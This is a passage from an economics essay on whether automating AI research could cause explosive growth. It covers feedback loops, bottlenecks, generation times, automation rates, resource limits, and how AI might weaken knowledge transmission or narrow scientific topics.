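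But those who expect a bottleneck can reasonably reply that models have grown too, so the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory can run has not kept pace with its computing power. This is why Whitfill and Wu's two measures give opposite results. Whether there is a bottleneck then depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and whether AI can get better at learning from them. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel and would slow progress, but they think plausible workarounds could still allow an explosion. One workaround would be better research taste, since a laboratory that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. Several of the researchers interviewed expected choosing experiments to be harder for AI than carrying them out. One of them said that a few research ideas matter a great deal and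 many are mediocre.

Whitfill adds that the elasticity may not be constant. If it fell as AI labour multiplied, AI progress could take off for a while and then fizzle out once the elasticity dropped below 1. The evidence for the higher estimate comes from years when staff and chips grew together, and a software-only loop would quickly move outside the range those years cover. A projection that holds computing power fixed should therefore start with an elasticity below 1 and treat the higher estimate as an alternative.

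### Why an acceleration can stop or stay narrow

The loop can also weaken because AI improves some parts of its own design more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a model trained by two processes that use computing power, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the total, making the improvable process ten times as efficient cuts total computing power by 45 percent, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold gain in that process brings overall efficiency to 1.98 times its original level, and it can never go above 2. After those two gains, the improvable process uses about 1 percent of the computing power, so speeding it up further makes almost no difference. The paper calls this a growth spurt, in which the strength of the loop is above 1 for a while and then falls below it.

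A low limit on improvement can have the same effect even if AI can improve everything. If a piece of low-level code already uses chips at 50 percent of their potential, it can become at most twice as fast, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. AI probably helps most where improvements are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. New model designs are harder to test.

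An experiment by Cunningham and others at METR illustrates how easy gains can run out. It compared what AI agents and people spend to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people continued to find improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small task, so it is weak evidence about a whole laboratory. But it suggests that running more copies of the same AI gives sharply falling returns, even if a better AI could make further progress.

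An acceleration may also last but stay narrow. The loop needs only the capabilities that help find better algorithms, and these may improve much faster than those needed for other work. According to the paper, narrow progress would probably occur mainly in tasks whose answers are easy to check, including many parts of mathematics and coding as well as algorithm design. Data could cause the gap, since a model may get enough practice at writing training code but still lack good examples of other kinds of work. But a narrow system could discover something broadly useful, such as a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

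For broad capabilities to accelerate, the benefit they get from better algorithms must not shrink too quickly. The paper uses the term superelasticity for the percentage by which the response of capability to algorithms changes when A rises by 1 percent. The test adds the superelasticity to the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in A raises the yearly flow of new results, both directly and through better AI. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the total is above 1. If the flow rises by 1.2 percent but the superelasticity is −0.3, the total is 0.9. Algorithms then improve faster and faster while growth in broad capabilities slows.

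The paper's best guess is that the superelasticity is near zero for the capabilities that Epoch's index measures, because scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training computing power. This estimate again assumes that algorithms and computing power have the same effect. If many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the response could weaken once computing power stopped growing.

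### How quickly the loop can turn

In the equations so far, each discovery speeds up the next immediately. Ord argues that this makes runaway growth look easier than it is. In practice, a company has to finish a better model before it can use that model for research. Ord calls the time that one round of improvement takes the generation time. It ranges from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for designing a better way to train one, to decades for developing a successor to today's chip-making machines.

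Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough. Ord gives an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985, in which AI researchers repeatedly double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the process reaches that limit during the fourth year. From then on, speed doubles every three months, which is 16-fold growth each year, and the growth rate no longer rises.

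The simplest case above has the same problem. With λ/β at 1.2, A would be doubling every 19 days after five years, but a laboratory that needs three months to train a new model could not feed its gains back that quickly. Eth and Davidson list training time as the other major obstacle to an explosion, along with fixed computing power, and again see possible workarounds. Even with a minimum generation time, growth accelerates if each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord finds it plausible that the percentage would level off, so that growth would first speed up as machines replaced people, then continue at a high constant rate, and finally slow as A approached some ceiling. The type of hardware or algorithm, or a lack of training data, could impose that ceiling well before AI reached the limits of intelligence itself.

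Ord's argument also implies that measuring the loop's strength today can't settle whether growth will run away, because that depends on how A behaves over its whole future range, and a shortfall at one level can be made up at another. A strength above 1 today is evidence for runaway growth, but a strength below 1 doesn't rule it out. Ord recommends that companies also report their generation times. Even a constant speed-up would matter a great deal, since research that ran ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress each year.

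Trammell (2026) identifies a different limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Standard models hold λ constant however large R becomes, so enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell thinks this is implausible. If a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, its productivity would still not double in ten minutes, because engineers have to identify improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. He proposes that only a limited amount of research can usefully happen at once, and that the limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

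He sees two reasons for a limit in AI research. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips don't shorten that sequence. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI researchers may be much better at this than people because they can share code, experiment logs and memory, so automation could raise the limit a great deal at once, but AI would then have to keep raising it.

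Trammell distinguishes three cases by how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as research input, the usual calculation holds. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate.

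In the example with λ/β at 1.2, suppose the limit already binds at the start and rises in proportion to A^p. If p is at least 1, growth still runs away after 5.5 years. If p is 0.9, this takes nearly 14 years. If p is 0.83, A triples every year indefinitely, and if p is lower, growth slows down. A fairly small difference in how quickly AI learns to coordinate itself would thus determine whether growth accelerates, even with the same historical return to research.

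Nobody has estimated p. Trammell thinks past data on research effort are of little use for estimating it, because a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same fixed period to work on a problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT's training, and finding the group size at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes. Without a fixed period, the agents would use up the easy improvements, and that would look like a limit on working in parallel.

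## Adding the effect of higher output on research spending

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can speed up its research only through better algorithms. In the wider economy, research also raises output, and people can spend part of the extra income on machines and computing power that do more research. This loop works through any discovery that makes people richer, even one unrelated to AI.

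Richer countries have always spent more on research, but most of the money has had to buy people's time. If a country's income doubles, it can pay its scientists twice as much, but it doesn't get twice as many of them. The feedback loop between output and research becomes strong only when money can buy machines that do the scientists' work.

### How strong the spending loop is

Suppose output is proportional to A · K^α, where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and α is capital's share of income, about a third today. If people invest a constant share of output, capital grows in step with output, so both end up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at a third, a 1 percent rise in A eventually makes output 1.5 percent higher. The extra half percent comes from the capital added by investing part of the higher output.

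Let s be machines' share of research spending, and let θ, the bottleneck parameter, be zero so that this share stays constant. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(λs/(1−α) − β)

Trammell and Korinek give the resulting condition: growth keeps accelerating if λs/(1−α) is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the strength of the loop, which has to exceed 1:

(λ/β) · s/(1−α)

With the return to research, s and α all at a third, the strength is 0.17, so higher spending offsets about a sixth of the growing difficulty of research. If machines did all the research but production stayed as it is, the strength would rise to 0.5. Steady growth in A would double, from a third to two thirds of the population growth rate, but it would not accelerate. Trammell and Korinek treat technology as multiplying only labour and get a smaller rise, from a third to a half.

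The loop can exceed 1 only if machines also do most of the work in production. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the thresholds are:

| Machines' share of research spending | Capital's share of income needed for acceleration |
|---|---|
| 33% | 89% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 67% |

Automating only research could still cause a big temporary surge in growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years.

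### When machines can build machines

Automating production has a more reliable effect on growth. Trammell and Korinek start with the extreme case, in which machines can do every job in production. Growth then depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output, each machine can build 0.4 new ones. An economy that reinvests a fifth of its output and loses 5 percent of its machines to wear each year would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, which is close to the growth rate of the US economy with workers.

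Today, an invention that doubles productivity raises the level of output, but growth then returns to its old rate because labour is scarce. In the machine economy, doubling what each machine can build would permanently raise growth from 3 to 11 percent a year. If machines kept improving at a steady rate, the growth rate would keep rising. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future income, saving could not fall fast enough to prevent this.

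This can happen even if machines don't become cheap. As an economy accumulates capital, wages rise, so a robot that costs too much today eventually costs less than the worker it would replace. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect fast growth at some point if machines can do all human work at any finite cost, though their argument is little help in predicting when.

### Sectors that help one another

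Research sectors also speed each other up. Better chips run more AI researchers, who can design better chips. How many chips people buy depends on the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a growth model in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output finances further research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the feedback between sectors and the feedback through spending are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

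Their simulation, which they calibrate to trends in AI progress, automates all software research but only 5 percent of research in other sectors. It produces a singularity within six years.

A simpler network with three sectors shows how 5 percent could matter so much. In this network, the amount of AI labour is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips people buy. The return to research is 1 for software, 5 for chips and a third for general technology, with λ at 1 throughout. AI does all of the software research and 5 percent of the research in the other two sectors, and θ is zero. Each entry below gives the percentage by which the sector on the left eventually improves if the sector at the top improves by 1 percent, counting one trip round the loop.

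| | Software | Chips | General technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Chips | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| General technology | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

For example, software that is 1 percent better supplies 1 percent more AI labour. Since AI does 5 percent of chip research, the input to that research rises by 0.05 percent, and with a return of 5, chips become 0.25 percent better.

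The strength of the whole network is the factor by which an improvement multiplies with each pass through the table (the table's largest eigenvalue). All the feedback here runs through one quantity, AI labour, so the strength is the sum of the diagonal, 1 + 0.25 + 0.025 = 1.275. Software alone would be exactly at the threshold of 1, and the small amount of automation in chip research raises the total above it.

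Suppose software efficiency initially triples each year and chips initially improve by 35 percent a year, while other inputs to chip research grow by 7 percent a year and spending on chips by 3 percent. Growth then runs away after about six years. Most people would notice little until near the end, because general technology, which starts out growing by 1 percent a year, would be growing by only about 3 percent a year after five years.

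### Which assumptions matter most

The example is sensitive to the return to software research, which published evidence puts anywhere from 0.4 to 2. The lower it is, the more research AI must do in the other two sectors before growth can explode:

| Return to software research | Automation needed elsewhere if the return in chips is 5 | If the return in chips is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11% | 40% |
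| 0.7 | 5.5% | 20% |
| 1.0 | any | any |

With a software return of 0.4 and only 5 percent automation elsewhere, growth settles at a steady rate. General technology would grow by 2.7 percent a year instead of 1 percent. The return of 5 in chips is based on four decades of Moore's law and may not hold as transistors approach the size of atoms.

The example also assumes that better software speeds up research immediately and that software can improve without limit. After five years in the example, software is about a hundred million times as efficient as at the start. No known evidence suggests that so much improvement is possible.

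The assumption that θ is zero may matter even more. It lets AI contribute to chip research indefinitely while doing only 5 percent of the tasks. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, unlimited AI on 5 percent of the tasks would give only a one-time increase in research effort of about 8 percent. To get the same boost as before, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks, at a rate that starts at about 5 percent of the remaining tasks per year and reaches almost 50 percent by the fifth year.

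Davidson and colleagues considered this objection. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

### Weak links

Charles Jones doubts that automation will be fast enough for an early explosion. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that growth can accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of bottleneck tasks, which he calls "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide what to calculate. He still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the essay, he also accepts that AI capabilities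 will keep improving very rapidly.

The numbers behind this view come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which models the economy as a set of tasks with σ at 0.3. They base this value on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which are below 1. They also cite computers' share of income in private business, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computing power kept growing enormously. If computers substituted easily for everything else, their share should have risen.

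At this value of σ, infinite productivity in only part of the work raises output surprisingly little. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, an estimated third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20 percent. If machines did 95 percent of all tasks infinitely well, output would be about 3.6 times as high, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the last 5 percent. These calculations leave out any effect on research.

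Their full simulation includes research and the spending loop. A constant share of output pays for research, machines take over tasks in research and production together, β is 3, and the population grows by 1 percent a year. They run it once with machines improving as they have in US private business since 1950, and once as if every industry's machines improved like those of the computer industry:

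| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of all loops together | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the private business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. Growth eventually approaches 19 percent a year, but this takes centuries because the loops are slightly too weak for an explosion. In the computer industry case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Even when the loops are twice as strong as an explosion requires, it takes decades because machines first have to take over the remaining tasks.

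Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines can never do. Growth eventually falls to a low rate if this share is 3 percent, and explodes if machines can do everything. In the private business case, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth data before then which path the economy was on.

The historical evidence they rely on is less solid than their model. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took over each one, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum by which machines improved faster than people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their main finding about the past, that most US productivity growth came from handing more tasks to rapidly improving machines, would lose its support.

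### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

Both sides can accept that σ is below 1 and still expect very different growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divide largely to how serious a constraint people think weak links are. In the model, this depends mostly on x, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. When capital's share of income is stable, growth in income per person is roughly

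people's own improvement + x/(1−σ)

The second term is the gain from concentrating people on fewer tasks, as in automated research. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, this gives:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year (x) | Years for human tasks to halve | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 | 2.9% |
| 4% | 17 | 6% |
| 9% | 8 | 13% |
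| 20% | 3.5 | 29% |

Actual growth is somewhat below 2.9 percent today, partly because other influences on productivity have been negative in their data.

The last two rows correspond to a real disagreement. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, describes Jones's "Moore's Law Everywhere" scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. By the formula above, his forecast implies that machines take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks each year, compared with a little under a tenth in Jones's scenario.

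The value of σ matters less over the range that Jones and Tonetti consider. Under their formula, an explosion requires an automation rate of about 2.25 percent a year if σ is 0.1, 1.75 percent if it is 0.3, and 1.25 percent if it is 0.5. The gap between the historical rate and the optimists' forecasts is many times larger than the differences among these thresholds. The value of σ would be decisive only if it were close to 1.

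Estimates of x differ sharply between kinds of work. Tadepalli estimates that the remaining work in AI research shrinks by 60 percent every few months, which implies an x of more than 90 percent a year. The long-run figure for US private business is 1.7 percent. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A projection for the whole economy therefore needs a separate automation rate for physical work and personal care, which together account for a large share of what people pay for, rather than the rate for software. If machines took over half of people's current tasks within a year and then made no progress on the other half, growth would surge and then fade.

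Very rapid automation also needs enough machines. Trammell and Korinek review a result by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines, rather than people, become the scarce input if automation outpaces capital accumulation. The economy then behaves like the one in which machines build machines, and it grows only as fast as it can produce more machines.

### Paying for the machines

A growing economy has to add machines every year to produce more. If it needs capital worth 2.5 years of output and 5 percent of that capital wears out each year, it must invest 20 percent of output to grow by 3 percent a year. At 13 percent growth it must invest 45 percent, and at 30 percent growth nearly 88 percent. Few people would accept consuming only an eighth of what they produce. Jones and Tonetti keep investment at 20 percent of output in their simulations, which lets the ratio of capital to output fall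 as growth rises. At 30 percent growth, capital would fall to about 0.6 years of output, so each dollar of machinery would have to be more than four times as productive as it is today to sustain that growth.

Spending on computing power would reach a similar limit sooner. Trammell and Korinek put US spending on information processing equipment at less than 2 percent of GDP, which leaves plenty of room for a temporary increase. Suppose a tenth of that went to AI research, and laboratories wanted to triple their computing power every year while each dollar bought 35 percent more of it every year. Their spending would reach about 10 percent of GDP after five years, and soon afterwards it could not grow faster than the economy. A rising share of GDP for AI research therefore has a level effect, possibly a large one, like the rising share of Americans in research. After that, computing power could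 keep growing as fast only if output grew faster too.

Investors also need to expect a profit. In some fully endogenous models, called Schumpeterian models, an innovator earns money only until someone else produces a better version. If AI makes innovations come faster, each one earns money for a shorter time, so people invest less in the next. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research slows growth on balance. This would matter less to a government or a firm that uses its own discoveries, since it does not depend on selling them before rivals catch up.

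### Energy, land and the limits of technology

Trammell and Korinek don't expect natural resources to stop an acceleration soon. Less than 5 percent of income goes to land, energy and minerals, and the share isn't noticeably rising. People use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so people could extract more of them with enough energy.

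The effect of a fixed resource depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. If its share of income stays at 5 percent, output grows at 1/0.05, or 20, times the rate of productivity growth once machines do all the other work. A 1 percent annual rise in productivity would then sustain 20 percent growth, compared with 1.5 percent when capital's share is a third and the workforce is constant. With the fixed resource, growth is fast but steady instead of accelerating endlessly. If machines did research as well, growth could accelerate despite the fixed resource. With capital's share at 95 percent and β at 3, this would happen as long as machines did more than 15 percent of the research.

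A resource that nothing can replace has a much stronger effect. Its share of income rises as other inputs become abundant, and in the end output can grow only as fast as people learn to use the resource more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek show that if the return to research is below 1, growth eventually slows even though machines do everything. With fully automated research and a β of 3, however, growth would not start to slow until the resource's share of income had risen to about a third, so that share would give an early sign of the limit. Energy is hard to replace in the short run, which is why new data centres may have to wait for power stations, but it is estimated to be much easier to replace over longer periods.

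With rapid growth, the economy would also reach these limits sooner. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach the rate at which sunlight arrives in almost 290 years with growth of 3 percent a year, but in only 32 years with growth of 30 percent.

Research may also need information that only a working economy produces. Trammell and Korinek note that people learn much by making and using things, and that even many virtual Einsteins might run short of such experience. If so, the useful input to research would grow with output rather than computing power. The speed of a software explosion would then be limited by how fast factories, hospitals and customers generate new data, and would therefore depend on the spending loop.

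The stock of possible discoveries may be finite too, in which case β must eventually rise without bound and growth of A must stop. In the three-sector example, suppose software could become at most 1,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. It would reach that limit after a little more than three years, when chips were improving by about 50 percent a year and general technology by 1.5 percent. The loop through software would then end, about three years before growth would otherwise have run away.

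## Checking whether AI weakens the knowledge that later research depends on

In all the calculations so far, later researchers can use everything that earlier ones found, and they are as able as the people who trained them. AI could undermine both assumptions while it speeds up research. Beginners may not learn to do the work that AI does for them. AI summaries may leave out something that later turns out to matter, and researchers with similar tools may all pursue the same ideas. Any of these could leave growth lower once the surge has faded.

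### Training the next generation

Professionals know many things they can't write down, and beginners learn these mostly by working alongside them. For example, a junior banker who fills in a financial model sees how a senior partner turns it into advice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) studies what happens when such work is automated.

In the 2026 revision of his model, people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts. Novices do routine tasks for one expert and then become exactly as good as that expert. Each expert runs one project and hires ℓ novices for the tasks that machines can't do. Since there are as many novices as experts, only the best 1/ℓ of the experts get any novices, and the next generation consists entirely of copies of them. Growth per generation is

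1 + g = ℓ^κ

where κ measures how far the best experts are ahead of the rest. Growth therefore requires ℓ to be above 1.

If κ is 0.5 and a generation lasts 20 years, growth of 2 percent a year requires 2.2 novices per expert, so the best 45 percent of experts train all the novices. If machines take over 30 percent of the novices' work, each expert needs only 1.5 novices, and the best 65 percent do the training. Output rises at once because the machines are more productive and more experts are at work. But the average novice now learns from a worse expert, so growth falls to 1.1 percent a year. Growth would stop if machines took over 55 percent of the novices' work.

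Every novice still has a job in this example, so figures on entry-level employment would not show the loss. Novices would pay to work for a better expert, but they have no savings, and no bank will lend against a skill it cannot verify or repossess. They can only offer to work for very little, and Ide shows that the most skilled experts would prefer machines even if novices worked for free.

The 2025 version also lets novices have ideas of their own, which makes the loss smaller. If machines take over a share a of entry-level tasks, and a share x of growth comes from passing on expertise, annual growth falls by

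100 · (1 + g) · [1 − (1 − a · x^(1/κ))^(κ/T)] percentage points

where T is the length of a generation in years. Ide sets g at 2 percent, T at 20, κ at 0.5 and x at 65 percent, and also tries other values of x and κ:

| Entry-level tasks automated (a) | x = 50% | x = 65% | x = 80% | x = 65%, κ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

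To show how the loss builds up, he combines the 30 percent case with a forecast that AI will raise productivity by 7 percent over ten years. After about 35 years, output falls below what it would have been without AI, and after a century it is 20 percent lower.

Ide calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and the main text of the 2026 revision no longer gives an estimate. The value of x is the weakest input. Ide takes the midpoint of estimates of how much productivity growth comes from technology spreading between countries, then doubles it on the assumption that spread within a country contributes as much. Little of that spread may happen through mentors teaching apprentices. The model also assumes that for any level of expertise, someone better exists. In a real population, copying the best practice raises the average only until everyone has caught up, and after that growth needs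 new ideas. Without a steady supply of them, the loss would lower the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

The link between mentors and skill has better support. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues of a Fortune 500 company, where younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Another study found that economists who graduated in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years. Neither study is about AI. Ide says the evidence that automated tools have already weakened the skills of junior staff in finance and surgery is anecdotal.

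### When growth rises instead, and whether human skill still matters

In Ide's model, automation does not always slow growth. AI may create routine work that only people can do, just as spreadsheets automated clerks' arithmetic but created data to clean and formulas to check for junior analysts. When experts need more novices for such work, expertise spreads faster. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm either.

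Machines may also need less supervision than novices, which would let an expert run more projects and perhaps hire more novices in total. But if the supervision a project needs is the sum of what its tasks need, an expert has time for at most a fixed number of novices, and supervising machines takes some of that time. Growth rises only if automation saves more than a proportional share of supervision, for example because smaller teams are easier to coordinate. Ide thinks generative AI has so far displaced novices more than it has let experts expand.

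The 2025 version includes an AI assistant that raises weaker experts to its own level. This keeps output from falling below a minimum, but novices who expect to rely on the assistant have less reason to accept low pay in order to learn. Some economies that would otherwise keep growing get stuck at the assistant's level. This result assumes that nobody can learn from the assistant's reasoning. An AI tutor that explained itself well could spread expertise faster than apprenticeship, since it would not use any expert's time. Ide mentions this possibility but does not model it.

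Benjamin Jones's task model implies that lost human skill will matter little only once AI does nearly all the research. In the model, a 1 percent loss of skill among researchers slows research by 1 percent times people's share of the research budget. With the bottleneck parameter θ at −1 and an AI cost advantage of 100, that share is 91 percent when AI does half the tasks, 53 percent when it does 90 percent, and 9 percent when it does 99 percent. Until AI does nearly everything, human skill may even make it more useful. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports, in a review of earlier studies, that AI speeds up drug discovery most at companies with deep knowledge of the field, which can weed out false positives.

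In the ideas production function, lost training lowers n, the growth rate of research input. If researchers' skill grows 0.35 percentage points a year more slowly and people account for 91 percent of research, n falls by about 0.3 points. With λ at 1 and β at 3, this lowers long-run growth of A by 0.1 points. The loss would take more than 400 years to cancel the 59 percent gain from a fourfold surge. The loss cancels the gain much sooner in Ide's model because the gain there is only 7 percent and because lost skill lowers output directly, whereas here it only slows research. The loss also arrives late in Ide's model, phasing in between the tenth and twentieth years as today's novices replace today's experts.

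### What AI summaries leave out

AI could ease the burden of knowledge by condensing earlier work for researchers. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, ask what this does to the ideas that people have next. In their model, AI boils existing knowledge down to a digest, and a person combines the contents of the digest into something new. The size of the digest, x, is the stock of knowledge divided by the level of AI, so better AI produces a shorter one. With u as the logarithm of x, each researcher's productivity is proportional to

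exp(a·u − b·u²)

The constant a represents how much people gain from seeing more of others' findings, and b represents the burden of taking them in. Productivity is highest when u is a/(2b). A longer digest overwhelms the reader, and a shorter one leaves out useful material. Mi and colleagues give the example of grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which road builders later used to stop cars skidding on wet highways. A specialised AI tool for road building might have dropped the runway research as irrelevant.

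They then work out how a planner who runs the economy in everyone's interest would respond to faster progress in AI. In the long run, the digest gets longer if it was very short, and shorter otherwise. This makes researchers more productive if the digest was very short or too long. But if it was only somewhat too short, faster progress shortens it further and each researcher achieves less. Mi and colleagues call this range the "AI trap".

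Faster AI growth still raises long-run economic growth in the trap. On the balanced growth path the digest stays the same size, so knowledge must grow as fast as AI. The planner makes up for less productive researchers by employing more of them. For example, take a = 3, b = 1, a discount rate of 3 percent, the model's other two constants at 1, and half of all workers initially in research. If AI's growth rises from 2 to 2.5 percent a year, each researcher becomes about 5 percent less productive, but the planner raises the share of workers in research to 66 percent, so economic growth also rises from 2 to 2.5 percent.

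No real country could do that. If the share of workers in research stayed fixed, the same equations imply that growth would dwindle towards zero as AI kept improving, because a shorter digest would slow research and slower research would leave less new knowledge to condense. The trap is therefore more dangerous for an economy that doesn't respond to it than Mi and colleagues' growth result suggests.

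The trap also depends on the assumption that better AI always condenses more. Researchers who could choose how long the digest is would pick the best size, and they could also ask AI to search other fields. This objection is persuasive for material that researchers know they need, but weaker for the runway grooves, whose value to road builders nobody knew at the time. Mi and colleagues don't estimate a or b, so we can't tell from their model whether any actual field is in the trap. They also assume that AI never produces an idea of its own.

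If AI filters out the same share of useful material every year, research is slower by a constant factor, which lowers the initial surge, m, in a projection. If that share grows with the literature, past discoveries help later ones less and less, which raises β and lowers long-run growth.

### Fewer topics

The best evidence on what AI has done to science so far comes from published papers. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The papers covered physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, according to Physics World. The researchers used a language model to identify research that relied on AI and checked a sample against experts' judgments. The model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.875 out of 1.

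The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.85 times as many citations and become research leaders 1.4 years earlier. But it also reports that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63 percent and reduces engagement between scientists by 22 percent. Chemistry World's *AI research tools benefit individual scientists but may slow scientific progress* describes this as a shift towards the areas richest in data.

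These comparisons are between scientists who chose to use AI and scientists who did not, and the two groups may differ in funding, ambition or field. The threefold gap in papers is therefore not a measure of m. The same problem affects the narrowing, since AI may have spread first in subjects already concentrating on fewer questions. The period also includes many tools much older than today's language models.

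Even if AI caused all of the narrowing, the direct loss of research output would be small. Suppose the same researchers work on 4.63 percent fewer topics, and overlapping work within each topic makes λ 0.5. Each remaining topic then gets 4.9 percent more researchers but produces only 2.4 percent more results, so total output falls by 2.3 percent. A surge of 3.3 would become 3.2. If λ were 1, the narrowing would not reduce output.

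The indirect harm could be larger, because new ideas often combine old ones from different fields. With 4.63 percent fewer topics, there are 9 percent fewer possible pairs of topics to combine. But researchers never try most pairs, and nobody knows whether the missing ones would have been valuable.

AI can also widen research. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hill and Stein of the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold2. After its release, basic research increased on proteins with previously unknown structures, relative to proteins whose structures were already known. This may be because AlphaFold2 provided information where there had been none, whereas a tool that finds patterns in existing data works best where data are plentiful. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, from the group behind the study of papers, likewise calls for AI "tuned to surprise" that expands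 what scientists can observe and test. Without such AI, the group expects scientists' incentives to keep favouring known territory.

### Why companies may aim for smaller steps

Companies may choose safer research even if AI makes ambitious research easier. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, a company innovates by combining two ideas and chooses how far apart they are. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but success adds more to knowledge and earns the company more. As in other Schumpeterian models, an innovation earns money only until a competitor makes a better one.

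AI takes over a share of research tasks and helps most with distant combinations, which encourages companies to attempt them. But it also helps their competitors, so a big, risky project has less time to earn a profit. Under specific conditions, as AI's share of the tasks grows, companies aim for more distant combinations up to a certain share and for closer ones beyond it.

Knowledge can still grow faster after that point, because growth depends on both how often innovations arrive and how much each one adds. If AI doubles the number of innovations and each adds 30 percent less, growth rises by 40 percent. If each adds 60 percent less, growth falls by a fifth. In the model's simulations, growth can rise throughout or rise and then fall. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that if the typical innovation adds sufficiently little to knowledge, companies choose less ambitious projects than would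 be best for society, so a government could raise welfare by rewarding ambitious research.

In two models by Joshua Gans, the turning point is the other way round. Weak or moderate AI favours incremental research because it makes familiar areas easier to explore, while very capable AI leads scientists to pursue more novel work. In his models, more novel work can slow growth despite the direct gains in productivity, because scattered discoveries leave more gaps between them. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether better AI will make research more or less ambitious, or that more ambitious research always raises growth.

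In a projection, m should include the change in step size. An AI system that makes discoveries four times as frequent but half as large produces a twofold surge. Counts of papers or patents would not reflect the smaller size of the discoveries.

### Putting the losses into a projection

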